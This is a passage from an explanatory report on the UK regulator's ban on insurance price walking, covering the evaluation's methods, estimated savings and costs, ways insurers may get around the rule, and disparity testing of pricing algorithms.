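| Motor, new customers | £458.24 | £569.38 |
| Motor, existing customers | £437.48 | £460.19 |
| Motor, existing minus new | −£20.76 | −£109.19 |

After the ban, the gap between new and existing customers' premiums nearly halved in home insurance but grew more than fivefold in motor insurance. Chan and colleagues count both changes as improvements. Existing motor customers pose a lower risk on average, so they should pay less than new ones, but before the ban they paid almost as much. Insurers' margins now rise much less steeply with tenure, which indicates that motor pricing has become fairer, even though the premium gap alone would suggest the opposite.

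These figures don't show what the ban itself did, since inflation was also pushing up prices. Every insurer had to comply from the same day, so there was no untreated group for comparison. Chan and colleagues instead compared policies that insurers had price-walked heavily with those they had price-walked little or not at all. They grouped policies by insurer, broker, sales channel and type of cover. For each group *g*, they estimated how quickly margins had risen with tenure before the ban:

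$$\text{margin}_i = \pi_g\,\text{tenure}_i + \text{controls}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here π<sub>g</sub> is the average rise in margin for each extra year that a customer stays. They then tested whether prices fell more, or rose less, in the groups with more price walking:

$$\text{price}_i = \alpha_g + \tau_t + \beta\,(\hat{\pi}_g \times \text{after}_i) + \varepsilon_i$$

In this equation, α<sub>g</sub> captures lasting differences between groups, τ<sub>t</sub> captures monthly changes that affect all groups, such as inflation, and *after* is 1 for policies that start after the ban. A negative β means the ban reduced prices more in groups that had more price walking before it.

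For motor insurance, β was about −247. Multiplying it by the fall in average price walking gives an estimated saving of £6.63 a policy (range £0.68 to £12.59). These figures imply that the annual rise in margins shrank by about 2.7 percentage points. Across 27.9 million motor policies a year, that is a saving of about £185 million annually. The discounted total over ten years is £1.6 billion (range £163 million to £3.0 billion). The FCA had predicted £2.5 billion for motor insurance and £4.2 billion for both markets.

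Chan and colleagues suggest that weaker competition may explain the lack of a significant effect in home insurance, since the ten largest insurers have about 80% of the home market compared with 65% of the motor market. Or the effect may have been too small for their method to detect.

### How much weight can the £6.63 bear?

The motor result is less certain than the headline range suggests. All versions of the analysis in the FCA's technical annex point to lower motor prices, but the overall effect is no longer statistically significant when the analysts control for customers' characteristics or keep more of the extreme prices. The true margin of error may also be wider than reported, because the calculation treats each group's price-walking estimate as exact.

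Insurers' responses may have distorted the comparison too. An insurer that lost income on heavily price-walked policies could have raised prices on other policies, which would make the ban look more effective than it was. Many insurers changed their prices before January 2022, which would make the ban look less effective.

The FCA could have gathered stronger evidence by applying the ban to a randomly chosen group of insurers a year before the rest. But those insurers would have had to compete with rivals that could still sell the first year's cover below cost, so the results would not have shown exactly what a market-wide ban does.

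The evaluation found that long-standing customers generally benefited and new customers lost access to some cheap deals. Chan and colleagues also could not tell whether the losers were mainly savvy switchers or people short of money who had depended on those deals, because they had data on policies but not on customers' finances. Matching a survey to the policies, as the FCA had done in its original market study, could have helped answer this.

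As expected, newer customers became somewhat more likely to switch and long-standing customers less likely, while the overall switching rate changed by only about one percentage point in each market.

The evaluation found little change in quality apart from the higher cover limits and excesses. Average claims payouts were stable until 2023, but many later claims had yet to be settled. The share of policies that included common features, such as legal cover, barely changed. However, a quarter of the sampled firms didn't sell the basic "essentials" policies that had spread after the ban, so the data may have missed some of the decline in cover.

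### What did it cost, and what do critics say?

Firms could choose whether to report their compliance costs, and only nine home insurance firms and six motor insurance firms did. Average costs per firm, with the FCA's earlier predictions, were:

| | Small firms | Large firms |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | £5.0 million (predicted £2.2 million) | £6.3 million (predicted £9.4 million) |
| Each year afterwards | £0.8 million (predicted £0.3 million) | £1.2 million (predicted £0.7 million) |

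These averages could be too high, because firms with high costs may have been more willing to report them. They also cover all of the FCA's measures in both markets. If each firm spends about £1 million a year on compliance, the total for 185 firms would match motorists' savings on the central estimate, and the total for 19 firms would match them on the lowest. The savings are also a transfer from insurers to customers, while compliance uses staff time and computing that could have gone to something else.

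Fairer Finance partly blames the ban for thinner cover. It points out that many car policies no longer cover windscreens, and that customers may not realise how much a replacement costs. It also says the ban helped push prices up. The evaluation doesn't support this for average motor prices, but new customers lost some cheap deals.

CFOtech UK's *UK insurers revisit pricing as FCA reforms bite back* (2026) quotes Sarah Vaughan of the consultancy Angelica Solutions, who thinks some insurers are bringing back old pricing habits through stripped-back products. She cites an analysis by the accounting firm EY, which found that the ratio of new to renewal premiums in motor insurance was moving back towards its level before the ban. That is a good reason to investigate, but a change in the mix of drivers could also move the ratio. Only a comparison with expected claims could distinguish between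 these explanations. Vaughan suggests learning from Ireland, which restricts price walking after the first year but lets insurers offer discounts to new customers.

### Where the overcharge can go next

An insurer that has to lower one price can raise another. Suppose Tarn cuts its premium to £255, then charges an extra £30 to the half of its customers who pay monthly. The average overcharge on the premium alone is £5, or 2% of cost, so Tarn appears to pass the test. Including the monthly payment charge raises the average to £20, or 8% of cost, and Tarn fails again. The extra charge also falls on the people least able to pay for a year's cover at once.

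Fairer Finance has accused insurers and brokers of making very high profits from monthly payments. The FCA also studied this market, and its *Regulatory Priorities* (2026) reports that prices have fallen since the study began, saving customers an estimated £157 million a year. More than half of the firms the FCA challenged over fair value cut their prices or changed how they review them.

Chan and colleagues describe two ways to get around a rule on pricing for new and renewing customers. In brand cycling, an insurer launches a brand with low prices, raises them for everyone once the brand has enough customers, then attracts new buyers with another brand. Within each brand, new and renewing customers pay the same. In tiered pricing, the insurer renames its existing policy "Gold" and sells new customers a cheaper "Bronze" version. Some customers do want less cover, so the regulator has to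 judge each case. Comparing prices with costs across all of an insurer's brands would make brand cycling much easier to spot.

A cheaper policy can also provide worse cover. UK insurers have to submit standard measures of what their products deliver, and the FCA's *General insurance value measures reporting* rules allow it to publish them. Motor insurers' claims costs fell from 64% of premiums in 2022 to 56% in 2023, and the share for combined home policies fell from 50% to 45%. Chan and colleagues attribute this to wider market conditions rather than the ban on price walking. Whatever the cause, customers got less back for each pound they paid, and a regulator that looked only at price walking would have missed it.

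### Can firms manipulate the numbers?

The cost benchmark depends on the insurer's own forecast of claims, so the insurer can easily hide an overcharge by raising its forecast. If Tarn adds £60 to the forecast for every customer who is unlikely to leave, their average overcharge appears to fall from £80 to £20. Forecasts can also change for innocent reasons. Several firms in the FCA's evaluation changed how they calculated expected claims during the period, which made their margins before and after the ban harder to compare.

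The regulator can check forecasts against the claims that insurers later pay. Individual claims vary widely, so this works only for large groups. If claims have a standard deviation of £1,500 per customer, the average for 30,000 customers has a standard error of about £9, and a forecast inflated by £60 would be easy to detect. For 500 customers, the standard error is about £67, so the same manipulation could easily go unnoticed. The regulator might need several years of data from a small insurer.

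Testing many groups creates the opposite problem. If a regulator runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it has a 64% chance of at least one. It can reduce the risk by choosing the main comparisons in advance and checking any surprising result on new data.

Detailed monitoring also threatens privacy. The FCA's request included customers' full postcodes and dates of birth, and a survey of vulnerability may add illnesses, debts and bereavements. The firm should not receive the survey answers, because it could use a list of customers who struggle with money to exploit them. The regulator or an independent body could match the survey to the policies and give the firm only averages for large groups.

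### Keeping the disparity test

The same data would also improve disparity tests. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that discrimination law fits algorithms better than the human decision-makers it was designed for. An algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, and an investigator can run it again with different inputs to see what changes. The main obstacle is a lack of information, since a rejected applicant may not know that an algorithm was involved and sees only her own result.

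Kim and Eisler propose three remedies: testing algorithms with fictitious applicants, requiring firms to report outcomes by protected class, and giving regulators a right to audit overall results without demanding source code. Fictitious applicants would work well for new insurance quotes but not for renewals, since an investigator can't easily invent someone who has been a customer for ten years. Rerunning the insurer's model with a different customer tenure would avoid this problem. Kim and Eisler limit their argument to disparities between protected groups, so they don't claim that these methods would detect harm that falls equally on everyone.

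At Tarn, the regulator should run the disparity test on overcharges as well as premiums. The gap between the protected class and the comparison group is only 1.6% of the premium, but the protected class's average overcharge is 18% higher. That is a reason to look for discrimination, such as a proxy for race among the retention model's inputs. If the regulator found such a proxy, members of the protected class could have a legal claim that Tarn's other overcharged customers would not.

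Disparity tests should also cover remedies for exploitation. If approvals fall more for the protected class after a lender introduces an affordability check, the test will reveal the gap. The regulator can then follow applicants on either side of the new cut-off to see whether those it excludes are better off without the loan. If they would have gained from the loan, the check is too strict, and the protected class is bearing more of the harm.
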